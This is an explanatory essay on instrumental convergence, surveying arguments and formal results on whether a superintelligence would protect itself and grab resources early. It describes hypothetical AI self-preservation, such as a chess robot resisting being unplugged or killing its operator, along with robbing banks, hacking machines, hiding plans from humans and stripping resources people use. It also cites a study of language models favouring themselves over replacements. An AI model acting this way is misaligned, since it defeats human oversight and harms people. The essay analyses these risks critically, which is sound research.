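# Would a superintelligence guard its own survival, and would it seize resources early?

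## What is being claimed about a superintelligence's survival and its haste?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to want some of the same things as means to those aims, chiefly survival and resources. Philosophers and computer scientists use it to predict the behavior of a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every field. The thesis is attractive because it allows some predictions even though nobody knows what such a system would aim at. One is that a superintelligence would guard its own survival, even against dangers it cannot name in advance. Another is that it would take control of matter, energy and computing power early, before anything could get in the way.

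An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. For someone driving to the coast, reaching the coast is the final goal and getting fuel is an instrumental one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar example in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), to explain why instrumental goals are easier to predict than final ones. Drivers head to many different places, but nearly all of them stop for fuel.

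Most of this literature models the agent as maximising expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is to the agent, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a chess-playing robot gets one unit of utility for every game it wins. A plan that guarantees 100 wins has an expected utility of 100. A plan with a 60% chance of 200 wins and a 40% chance of none has an expected utility of 120, so the robot chooses the second plan.

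Time affects the robot's calculation in two ways that are easy to confuse. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that something destroys the agent, stops it or takes its resources. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the robot has a 99% chance of lasting the year and about a 37% chance of lasting the century. The pure discount rate, ρ, is part of the agent's preferences. It is how much less the agent values an outcome per unit of delay, merely because the outcome comes later. At 5% a year, a win next year is worth about 0.95 of a win today, even if the robot is certain to be there to play. Machine learning researchers usually express this preference as a discount factor, γ, which is the weight on the next time step relative to the current one. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a win ten days away keeps about 90% of its weight. With γ = 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%, so the robot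 gives very little weight to anything more than a week away.

### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented his analysis of self-improving machines at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007 (Omohundro, 2007). The accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), lists efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity as four "natural drives". "The Basic AI Drives", a better-known paper, followed within months. Its abstract defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro (2008) opens the paper itself by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He answers that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and go after resources without regard for anybody's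 safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest account, using a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. When a roboticist tries to unplug it, the robot predicts that it would win no games unplugged. Plans that keep it plugged in therefore score higher, and staying plugged in becomes an instrumental goal, even though nobody built in a fear of death. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently, since nothing in its utility function puts a negative weight on murder. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to protect itself against accident and theft by hardening its body and storing redundant copies of its data in several places.

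The robot has a separate reason to acquire money and computing power. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors. This gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks if it has to.

The two routes depend on different conditions, as is clearest in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, which reduces each drive to a single "if". The drive for self-protection follows if "being turned off means that you play no chess", and the drive for resources follows if more resources make for better chess. Either condition can hold without the other. A robot that already plays perfectly may gain nothing from a faster computer, but it still can't win games after somebody unplugs it. Omohundro also concedes that the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, though he thinks these goals are irrelevant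 to most real systems.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, certain values are convergent because, for most final goals and in most circumstances, "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The five he names are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He did not much like the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that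 people do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the same list to far more readers.

Bostrom's formulation moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do, and that step needs scrutiny. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that something would be useful for an agent's goals, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. "The agent has a reason to survive" means only that survival would be useful for its goals. How much the agent would do to survive depends on what else it values and what else it could be doing.

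### Three claims

Talk of a superintelligence protecting itself and its supplies usually mixes the following:

1. The agent has a reason to survive.
2. The agent has a reason to hold reserves against dangers it cannot foresee.
3. The agent has a reason to take resources early, well before it needs them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make three predictions about a superintelligence within a page of *Instrumental Convergence*. They expect it to want to survive, to want infrastructure so durable that neither a pandemic nor a nuclear explosion would threaten its power supply, and to prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a hundred years. All three may be right, but an argument that it would want to survive doesn't by itself show that it would want such durable infrastructure or prefer the faster plan.

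The claim about survival needs the fewest assumptions. Bostrom requires that the agent have a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and that it could, if it still existed then, make the goal more likely to be achieved. A robot that cares only about winning this afternoon's game has no such reason to survive until next week. The reason is also weaker when something else could pursue the goal equally well. If a robot's goal is that games get won, whoever wins them, and a stronger robot with the same goal could use its hardware, the first robot should hand the hardware over. Omohundro's reply to such cases is that a system is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's, so even a system with many copies will usually want to preserve itself.

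It isn't obvious what has to survive when a program can copy itself or move to another machine. Bostrom argues that preserving a particular body or running copy need not matter much, and that keeping the goal intact is in a sense more fundamental than survival. So "guarding its own survival" may in practice mean making sure that something with the same final goal carries on.

Reserves are different because they use resources that could otherwise go towards the goal. A robot that uses a tenth of its computing power for backups and guard duty has that much less for chess this year. It would accept this only if it gave real probability to dangers it cannot list, and believed that general-purpose things like energy, spare hardware or distant copies would help against many of them. If the only threat were one man who could pull its plug, guarding the plug would be enough. Bostrom gives part of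 the missing argument when he notes that extra resources could provide backup systems and perimeter defences. This shows that reserves have a use, but leaves open how large a reserve is worth having.

The claim that a superintelligence would seize resources early assumes that it would expect to lose something by waiting. An agent that wants an enormous reserve might be content to build it next century if the material will still be available then. It would have reason to act now if a rival might take the resources first, or because resources acquired sooner can be used for longer (Omohundro gives reasons of this sort). The expected harm from waiting must also exceed the expected harm from acting early, which can be dangerous because people may respond to the seizure by shutting the agent down.

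Yudkowsky and Soares describe pressures both to act early and to wait. A young superintelligence might have to act before it is ready, because humans could build a competitor and it does not control when. But it also has an incentive to hide what it is doing until people can no longer interfere. The wish to survive can therefore lead it to hurry or to wait, depending on whether a rival or human interference is the greater risk.

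### What the argument takes for granted

These claims all assume an agent whose final goal stays the same. An agent that expects to want something quite different later has less reason to keep its future self alive and supplied with resources. Omohundro and Bostrom both answer that keeping the final goal stable is itself an instrumental goal. The chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Both authors also allow exceptions. Bostrom's include an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that partners can trust it, and an agent that deletes part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler in *Philosophical Studies*, goes further and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to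 preserve its goals at all.

The agent must also plan competently enough to recognise how being unplugged would affect its goal and act on that. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, Omohundro (2009) says he does not care whether the system consists of neural nets or theorem provers, so long as it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, which is why he focuses on superintelligence.

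Maximising expected utility requires more than competence, and Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far to expect it. Omohundro argued in a talk of November 2007 that inconsistent preferences waste resources. His example is a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it drives in circles, burning petrol without ending up anywhere it likes better. He thought a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws, including ones that nobody has yet exploited. Bostrom thinks an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and saves itself some effort. Bostrom seems to be right, but the survival claim does not depend on this dispute, because a planner with a few inconsistent preferences can still work out that a robot cannot win games once it is unplugged. Exact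 calculations of how many resources to devote to safety, or how soon, depend much more on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility.

Finally, the agent must not place an overriding value on leaving other people's resources alone. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro allows for the same exception when he predicts that his systems will steal "unless we explicitly build in property rights". He thinks punishment can partly substitute for such values if it is reliable and outweighs what the thief gains. Punishment might restrain a chess robot where there are police, but it would do little to restrain an agent that nobody is strong enough to punish, so that agent's restraint would have to come from its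 own values.

This assumption matters much more to some of the claims than to others. An agent that firmly respects property can still protect itself and stockpile what it has made or bought. It can even hurry to acquire things that nobody owns, and Omohundro observes that most resources are in space. But it will not take the land, power stations and computers that people are already using.

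## Why would it protect itself against dangers it cannot foresee?

The reason to survive that Bostrom describes applies even to an agent that places no value on its own life, as long as its goal extends some way into the future. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it is alive and none once it is dead.

The strength of this reason depends on how much difference the agent would make. Suppose a chess robot wants only to win a tournament next month, and has a 70% chance of winning if it plays and no chance if somebody scraps it first. Surviving until the tournament adds 70 percentage points to its chance of winning. Suppose another agent wants a certain bridge to stand for a century, and a good engineering firm already looks after the bridge. If the agent's help raises the bridge's chances from 95% to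 96%, its survival adds only one point, and it should sacrifice itself for any repair that adds two points.

An agent may also have several final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival can help with one goal and obstruct another, so its usefulness depends on whether it helps with the whole set. A robot that wants to play chess and to do what people ask can play more chess if it stays plugged in, but it fails at its other goal if it stays plugged in after someone asks it to shut down.

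People could also directly give an AI the wish to live. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and well-meaning people who just want to interact with something more human-like. The instrumental argument would still apply even if nobody did this.

### What has to survive

Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds. A population of them would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. He suggests that it may then make more sense to track processes that share final values, which he calls "teleological threads", than to track bodies or memories.

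What the agent would protect depends on how its goal refers to itself. If the chess robot's goal is for this particular machine to win games, a copy's wins would not count. If the goal is for any program with its utility function to win, a copy would do just as well, and switching off the original would lose only what the copy lacks, such as memories formed since the last backup. The robot would then have little reason to resist being switched off just after a backup, provided that something would start the copy.

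An agent may give up part of its goal to protect the rest. Omohundro expects that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a system defeated in war would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. Suppose a defeated agent has a 90% chance of being destroyed if it refuses such a change, but could still spend a third of its effort on its original goal if it accepts. It should accept, because refusing would reduce its expected effort on that goal to a tenth.

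*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* bases its case against goal preservation on the claim that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail at means-ends reasoning. Even if that is right about what rationality requires, an agent that still has the goal, and chooses actions by their predicted effect on it, will usually predict that the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent drops it, and will therefore act to keep it.

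### Copies, distance and common causes

Besides the chess robot's hardened body and scattered backups, Omohundro expects a system to secure its computers against intruders, learn to recognise deception, and spread out copies of itself or proxy agents that work for the same goal. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere in the cosmos to keep strengthening the defences around that planet.

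Some of these measures require a forecast. An agent would invest in detecting deception, for example, only if it expected someone to deceive it. To see the value of dispersal, it only has to know that most disasters have a limited reach. A fire tends to destroy what is near it and spare what is far away, and so does an accident that nobody has ever imagined. Dispersal is therefore an obvious precaution against unforeseen dangers.

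The arithmetic looks very good at first. Suppose an agent keeps copies of itself at ten sites, each site has an independent 1% chance of loss every year, and the agent replaces any lost site before the next year begins. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 multiplied by itself ten times, or 10⁻²⁰. Now add a single cause, with a 0.1% chance per year, that destroys every site at once:

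| Number of sites | Chance that all fail independently in a year | Total yearly risk with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 1.10% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.10% |

The second site removes about nine tenths of the risk. Adding more than three barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Over a thousand years, that cause alone has a 63% chance of destroying every site, however many the agent has.

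Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, considered copies with no such common cause of loss. A fixed number of copies cannot last forever, because if the chance of losing them all stays constant, it will eventually happen. But they proved that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time for the agent to have some chance of surviving forever. In the example with a 1% risk per site, the agent could keep two sites through year 9, three through year 99 and four through year 999, adding a site each time the year gains a digit. After a billion years it would have eleven. The chance that it would *ever* lose all its sites in the same year is about 0.1%. The common cause in the table adds that much risk every year.

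Partial dependence between sites does less harm. In a toy example from Sandberg and Armstrong, some copies always share the same fate and the rest fail independently. If five of the ten sites always failed together, the chance of losing all ten would rise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹², which is still tiny. Causes that affect every copy are more dangerous. Some are internal, such as an error in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, and the agent could guard against these by running several independent replacement systems. Sandberg and Armstrong think that external common causes will always limit the scheme in practice, and that expanding it beyond some point brings no advantage.

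Data storage engineers face the same problem. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* lists causes that can hit every copy at once, including a large disaster, one administrator's mistake, a shared component such as a licence server, and a fast-spreading computer worm. Sites in ten countries may still have a single point of failure if they all take their updates from the same channel, as *DICOMPUTE* (2026) warns about distributed AI services. *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding* (2013) advises scepticism about extremely small failure probabilities that assume independence, and the figure of 10⁻²⁰ is one of these.

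Copies of a software agent are especially prone to failing together because they run the same code and have the same bugs. An attack or a manipulative argument that works on one copy will probably work on the others. A copy on another planet would escape an asteroid that hit Earth, but distance would do little about a flaw that every copy carries. The agent would need copies with different designs, or a better ability to find the flaw. But a copy that thinks differently may end up pursuing different goals, so the agent would have to give up some protection against shared flaws for some assurance that its copies still share its goals.

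### Reserves against dangers with no name

Dispersal protects what the agent already has, while a reserve of energy, raw materials or idle hardware helps it respond after a disaster. A defence against one danger usually works better against that danger than a general reserve that uses the same resources, so the main reason to keep a reserve is to prepare for dangers the agent has never thought of.

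Suppose an agent faces 100 dangers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of destroying it, and can name only 20 of them. With ten units of resources, it could eliminate ten of the named dangers and lower its yearly risk by about one percentage point. With the same ten units, it could instead build a reserve that lets it survive a quarter of all disasters, whatever their cause. The reserve lowers the risk by about 2.5 points, of which 2 come from the dangers it can't name. An agent that ignored those dangers would count only the other half point and choose the specific defences.

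So the agent does not have to know what the other 80 dangers are, but it does need an estimate of how much risk they add, and its own record of survival is a poor basis for one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it exactly. They proved that as AIXI survives in a risky environment, it grows increasingly confident that it is in a safe one. Its estimate of the chance of dying, on the course of action it is following, eventually falls to zero whatever the true risk is. The only event that could correct the estimate is its own death, which it cannot learn from.

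A simpler case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an agent begins by giving equal probability to a world with no risk and a world with a 1% yearly risk of death. After surviving for a century, it gives the risky world a probability of 27%, and after five centuries, 0.7%. If it does live in the risky world, it has just been lucky, and it will have cut its reserves for no good reason. It could partly correct for this by studying what has destroyed other things, such as species, companies and computer systems. Survival also doesn't lead AIXI to dismiss dangers it has always avoided. In one of the paper's examples, it never jumps off a cliff, so it never comes to believe that jumping is safe.

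Economists have studied how large a reserve is worth holding against risks to income. The idea that uncertainty about future income raises saving goes back to Keynes and Hicks, according to Heinzel and Peter's *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*. Kimball's *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1989; published in *Econometrica* in 1990) gave the theory its standard measure, which he called prudence. Prudence is how strongly an agent prepares for uncertainty, as distinct from risk aversion, which is how much the agent dislikes it.

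Kimball's model has two periods. The agent starts with resources w, uses c of them now, and receives an uncertain income y later. It chooses c to maximise

u(c) + E[v(w − c + y)],

where u is the utility of what it uses now, v is the utility of what it uses later, and E is the average over possible incomes. At the best choice, u′(c) = E[v′(w − c + y)], which means that one more unit is worth as much now as it is on average later. Uncertainty about y changes the choice only if it changes the right-hand side. If v′ is convex, or equivalently if the third derivative of v is positive, then spreading income out around the same average raises the expected value of an extra unit later, and the agent saves more. In plain terms, going from comfortable to poor must raise the value of an extra unit by more than going from comfortable to rich lowers it. Kimball measures the strength of the motive as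 −v‴/v″. For a small risk, the extra wealth that would leave current use unchanged is about half the variance of the risk times this number.

Suppose the agent has 100 units now and is certain to receive 50 later. If its utility is the logarithm of what it uses in each period, it uses 75 now and saves 25. Now suppose its later income is equally likely to be 0 or 100, so the average is still 50. It uses about 61 and saves 39. With a quadratic utility function, it would still save 25, even though it dislikes risk, because the third derivative of a quadratic is zero.

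A superintelligence might fail Kimball's condition. If each unit of energy wins the chess robot one more game, however many it has already won, its utility is linear in energy, and an uncertain supply gives it no reason to save. But it would still give up some wins to protect itself from destruction. Suppose it wins 100 games a year and has a 10% yearly chance of destruction, so it lasts ten years on average and wins 1,000 games. If it gives up five games a year for defences that cut the risk to 2%, it lasts fifty years on average and wins 4,750. (This counts distant wins as fully as near ones. A robot that valued distant wins less would give up fewer games for protection.) Kimball's condition therefore matters for stockpiles meant to even out a fluctuating supply, but much less for resources used to keep the agent in existence.

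A reserve also has to be worth something after the disaster. Janiak and Rojas King (2024), in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*, show that prudence is not enough to make consumers save more when they are uncertain about prices, and therefore about what their savings will buy. Money would be useless to the robot if the disaster destroyed the markets where the robot planned to spend it. Energy and spare hardware would keep their value through more kinds of disaster, though a solar storm might ruin the hardware.

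General capability has an advantage against dangers an agent cannot foresee, because better science and manufacturing let the agent turn whatever is left into whatever it turns out to need. *Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes two ways for something to last, "being many or being smart", and argues that a singular subject such as a civilization has to rely on being smart, but warns that this strategy runs into problems when the subject can modify itself. Bostrom suggests that a singleton, an agent that has no significant rival and can set policy for the whole world, may also have reason for restraint. If it is not certain to remain stable, it may prefer not to develop technologies that would threaten its stability or make a breakdown worse. Even an extremely cautious agent would not necessarily develop everything it could, because new capabilities can create dangers as well as remove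 them.

### The 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues in a footnote that this could apply even to an agent without enormous ambitions, such as one whose only goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, the agent could use extra resources to test repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each test would gain it less than the one before, but an expected-utility maximiser keeps going as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

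Suppose the agent gets one unit of utility if the 32 paperclips are right and nothing otherwise. It starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are wrong, and each test finds and fixes nine tenths of the remaining errors. The first test raises expected utility by 9 × 10⁻⁷, the second by 9 × 10⁻⁸, and so on. These gains never reach zero, so if tests use up no utility, the agent always has a reason to run another. If each test uses up 10⁻¹⁰ units, the agent stops after four, because the fifth would gain it only 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

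Even a tiny penalty per test can end the process. At 10⁻³⁰ units per test, the agent stops after 24 tests. Real tests would probably stop being useful even sooner, because repeating a test with the same faulty camera doesn't correct the fault. This is the common-cause problem again, and it would give an agent with free resources a reason to build different cameras, and then to look for errors in its theory of cameras.

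A drawback to taking resources deters an agent only if it affects something the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about its paperclips loses nothing by using up a city's electricity, however much the residents object. A reason to hold back could come from something else in its utility function, or from a danger to the paperclips, for instance if people would melt them down when they noticed where the electricity went. Delay can also be a reason. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk.

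Bostrom's footnote is therefore best read as a warning about resources that an agent can use with no downside. It shows that a goal can sound modest and still set no limit on precautions. But an agent with such a goal would not necessarily take over the world to double-check its work, because a takeover would almost always have some downside for the agent, even if it were a superintelligence.

### When the agent has no reason to survive

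An agent whose goal has a deadline has every reason to survive until then, but the goal gives it no reason to survive afterward. Whether a goal has a deadline depends on its exact wording. An agent that wants only to have made 32 paperclips by Friday has no reason to survive past Friday, but if it wants 32 paperclips to *exist*, it has to keep guarding them because they can rust.

A successor can make the agent dispensable. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal, and a proposed replacement would have a 90% chance if it really shared the goal and no chance if it didn't. The agent should step aside if it is more than two-thirds confident that the replacement shares the goal. Omohundro's point that a system is surer of its own commitment than of anyone else's is a reason to set the bar high, but a good enough replacement can still clear it. (Present language models show a cruder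 version of this pattern in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), favouring themselves when a replacement is slightly better and conceding when it is much better.)

Finally, some agents would get more reward by dying. Martin and colleagues define death for an agent that learns from rewards as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its total reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever. An agent that knows its environment and expects positive rewards will therefore avoid certain death, because zero is worse than what it would otherwise get. If all its rewards are negative, it will seek certain death as soon as it can.

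If such an agent expects ten more rewards of 0.6 each, living is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If every reward drops by 1, living is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. In standard models of reward learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change what the agent does. It matters here because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of living falls. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so, although they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

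Their theorem covers an agent that cares about the rewards it receives, which stop when it dies. An agent that cares about the state of the world is different, because the world continues after it dies. An agent that wants to minimise human suffering, for example, has negative utility in every future it can foresee, because each contains some suffering. But dying would not end that suffering, so the agent would still want to survive if it could help. It would have a reason to die if it believed the world would contain less suffering without it, perhaps because it uses up medicine that patients need or because criminals are about to take control of it. Gallow's simpler example of an agent with a reason to die is one whose only goal is to commit suicide. Under the assumptions of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad examines, any agent that prefers what it expects to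 happen after shutdown will try to press its own shutdown button.

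## Do the formal results show that it would?

An agent that wants to die is as easy to describe as one that wants to live, so single examples can't show how common either kind is. Several researchers have instead described an idealised agent mathematically and worked out what it would do under a wide range of goals.

### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide an imaginary universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. A resource can be anything that makes more actions possible, including technology. An action can change a region, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest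 sum of these utilities.

Suppose people live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that every state of the region has the same utility. Whether the agent leaves the region alone depends on whether it contains what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". This is a plan that borrows some resources, returns them all and produces more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later pay it back. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, because every step has to leave the agent with at least the resources it put in.)

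They prove three theorems about cheap lunches. Under the first, if a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then some equally good plan includes it, so the agent may take the lunch but doesn't need to. Under the second, if the new resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts something from the region.

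The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region but would gain more by using the region's resources elsewhere. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the resources would add more than Δu elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts some of them. Suppose the agent can achieve 100 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, a gain of 30. If Δu is 20, the agent takes some of the resources. If Δu is 50, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may leave the region alone.

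"Some" could be very little, because the theorems guarantee only one action that produces resources, which might be putting up a solar panel in an empty desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get near-total extraction in a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent a unit of energy and turns the cell into an X forever. The agent can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, the agent burns every cell in a region it is indifferent to, except perhaps one. If it does care about the region, it turns cells into 1s or burns them until at most one 0 is left. In both cases, people who liked their mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it.

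Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent with plenty of energy elsewhere would still take Earth's, unless taking it used more resources than it yielded. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. This answers the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant, but it doesn't establish what resources an agent would need to overcome people who resist. The agent in the model stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can attack it unless the modeller adds a special rule.

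The model also gives the agent no reason to hurry, because only the final state counts. If one plan strips a region at step 1, another strips it at step 900, and both end with the same universe at step 1,000, the two plans have the same utility. The agent chooses when to stop, so it has no deadline. A modeller could add a region that decays while the agent waits, but then the decay, not the theorems, would give the agent a reason to hurry.

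### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues studied an agent that moves between states, receives a reward in each, and maximises the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by γ. They asked how many reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a workshop. It can stay in the workshop, or move on to a library or a garden and remain there. The four possible end states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order. A very patient robot goes wherever the reward is 4. That is shutdown in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the robot stays on in the other 18.

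In their theorem, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" roughly by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions make each action optimal. "Most" therefore refers to mathematical possibilities and is not an estimate of how many real AI systems have such rewards.

Thorstad sets out the general result. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures open to it after another, and the agent can't reach the same places by some third action. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. In the example, staying in the workshop forever is a relabelled copy of staying shut down forever. Shutting down is less often optimal because it leaves the robot with only one future, while staying on also lets it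 go to the library or the garden.

In this model, the shutdown state has a reward like any other state, whereas in Martin and colleagues' model death is always worth zero. A designer who gave shutdown the highest reward would get a robot that shuts itself down. Turner (2022) nonetheless concludes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

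### What patience changes

The theorem holds for every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. But the size of the majority can depend heavily on γ. Suppose shutdown gives the robot 3 per step, the workshop 1 and the library 4. To reach the library, the robot has to spend a step in the workshop, where it earns 2 less than it would have earned shut down. It makes up for this only if it gives enough weight to later steps, which here means γ above 2/3. The same calculation for all 24 orders gives:

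| Discount factor γ | Orders in which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 12 of 24 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 14 of 24 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 16 of 24 |
| Above 2/3 | 18 of 24 |

A very short-sighted robot is as likely to shut down as to stay on, because it compares only the next two rewards. This still satisfies the theorem, which requires only that staying on is optimal at least as often as shutting down.

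Patience can also change which action seeks power. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the discounted total reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many goals.

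Suppose a robot can enter a hall or a lobby. The hall leads directly to three rooms, and the lobby leads to a corridor that leads to ten other rooms. The robot stays forever in whichever room it chooses. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of three rooms is worth 3/4 on average and the best of ten is worth 10/11. The hall has a power of 3/4 at every γ. The lobby's power is (1 − γ)/2 + 10γ/11, because the robot first has to pass through the corridor, which is worth 1/2 on average.

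The hall has more power when γ is near 0 (0.75 against 0.5), and the lobby has more when γ is near 1 (0.91 against 0.75). The order reverses at γ ≈ 0.61. The theorem does not rank these two actions, since neither set of futures contains a copy of the other. For a short-sighted agent, seeking power means opening up options soon, but for a patient agent it can mean making a slow investment, such as building a power station before starting on its goal.

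An agent may also not choose the state with more power. With γ near 0, the robot compares only the rewards for standing in the hall and in the lobby, so it enters each half the time. With γ near 1, it enters the lobby in 10 out of 13 cases, because each of the 13 rooms is equally likely to be the best. A low γ therefore weakens the link between power and choice, as well as changing what counts as power.

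None of these results is about taking resources from other people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that having more power in their sense only means being better able to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

### From most goals to likely behavior

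Thorstad tests the counting method with an environment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the robot's single shutdown state with a network of nine states, in each of which the robot harmlessly counts sheep. Once it enters, it can move among these states but never leave. For a patient robot with randomly shuffled rewards, there is now a 9 in 12 chance that its best state is in Dreamland. Counting sheep is therefore best in 75% of cases, the same share in which staying on was best before, even though the robot's other options haven't changed.

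The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are practically the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If nine sheep-counting states count as one, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states outside shutdown either. A defender of the theorem has to argue instead that the options outside shutdown differ in ways that matter to real goals. This is plausible for energy, which an agent could use to win chess games, cure diseases or make paperclips. But it is a claim about what agents are likely to want, which the theorem does not prove.

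Thorstad also objects that shuffled goals may have no bearing on an agent's actual goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that make him a criminal without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

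Turner's thesis contains the beginnings of an answer. Turner extends the results to "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, whose behavior somebody can redirect by changing a setting, and notes that useful training processes are often retargetable. Developers who can aim a training process at many goals can also aim it at the wrong one. Turner also proves that as the power at stake grows, a larger proportion of settings leads to power-seeking. But this does not give the probability that training will produce one of those settings. Training does not pick settings at random, so it could rarely produce power-seeking settings even if they make up most of the possibilities.

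Thorstad thinks language models are a reason to expect training to work fairly well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner's thesis distinguishes between an AI that knows what people want and one that does it, and a refusal in conversation is better evidence of the first. The refusal does count against the idea that such a system would have to interpret every instruction in an absurdly literal way.

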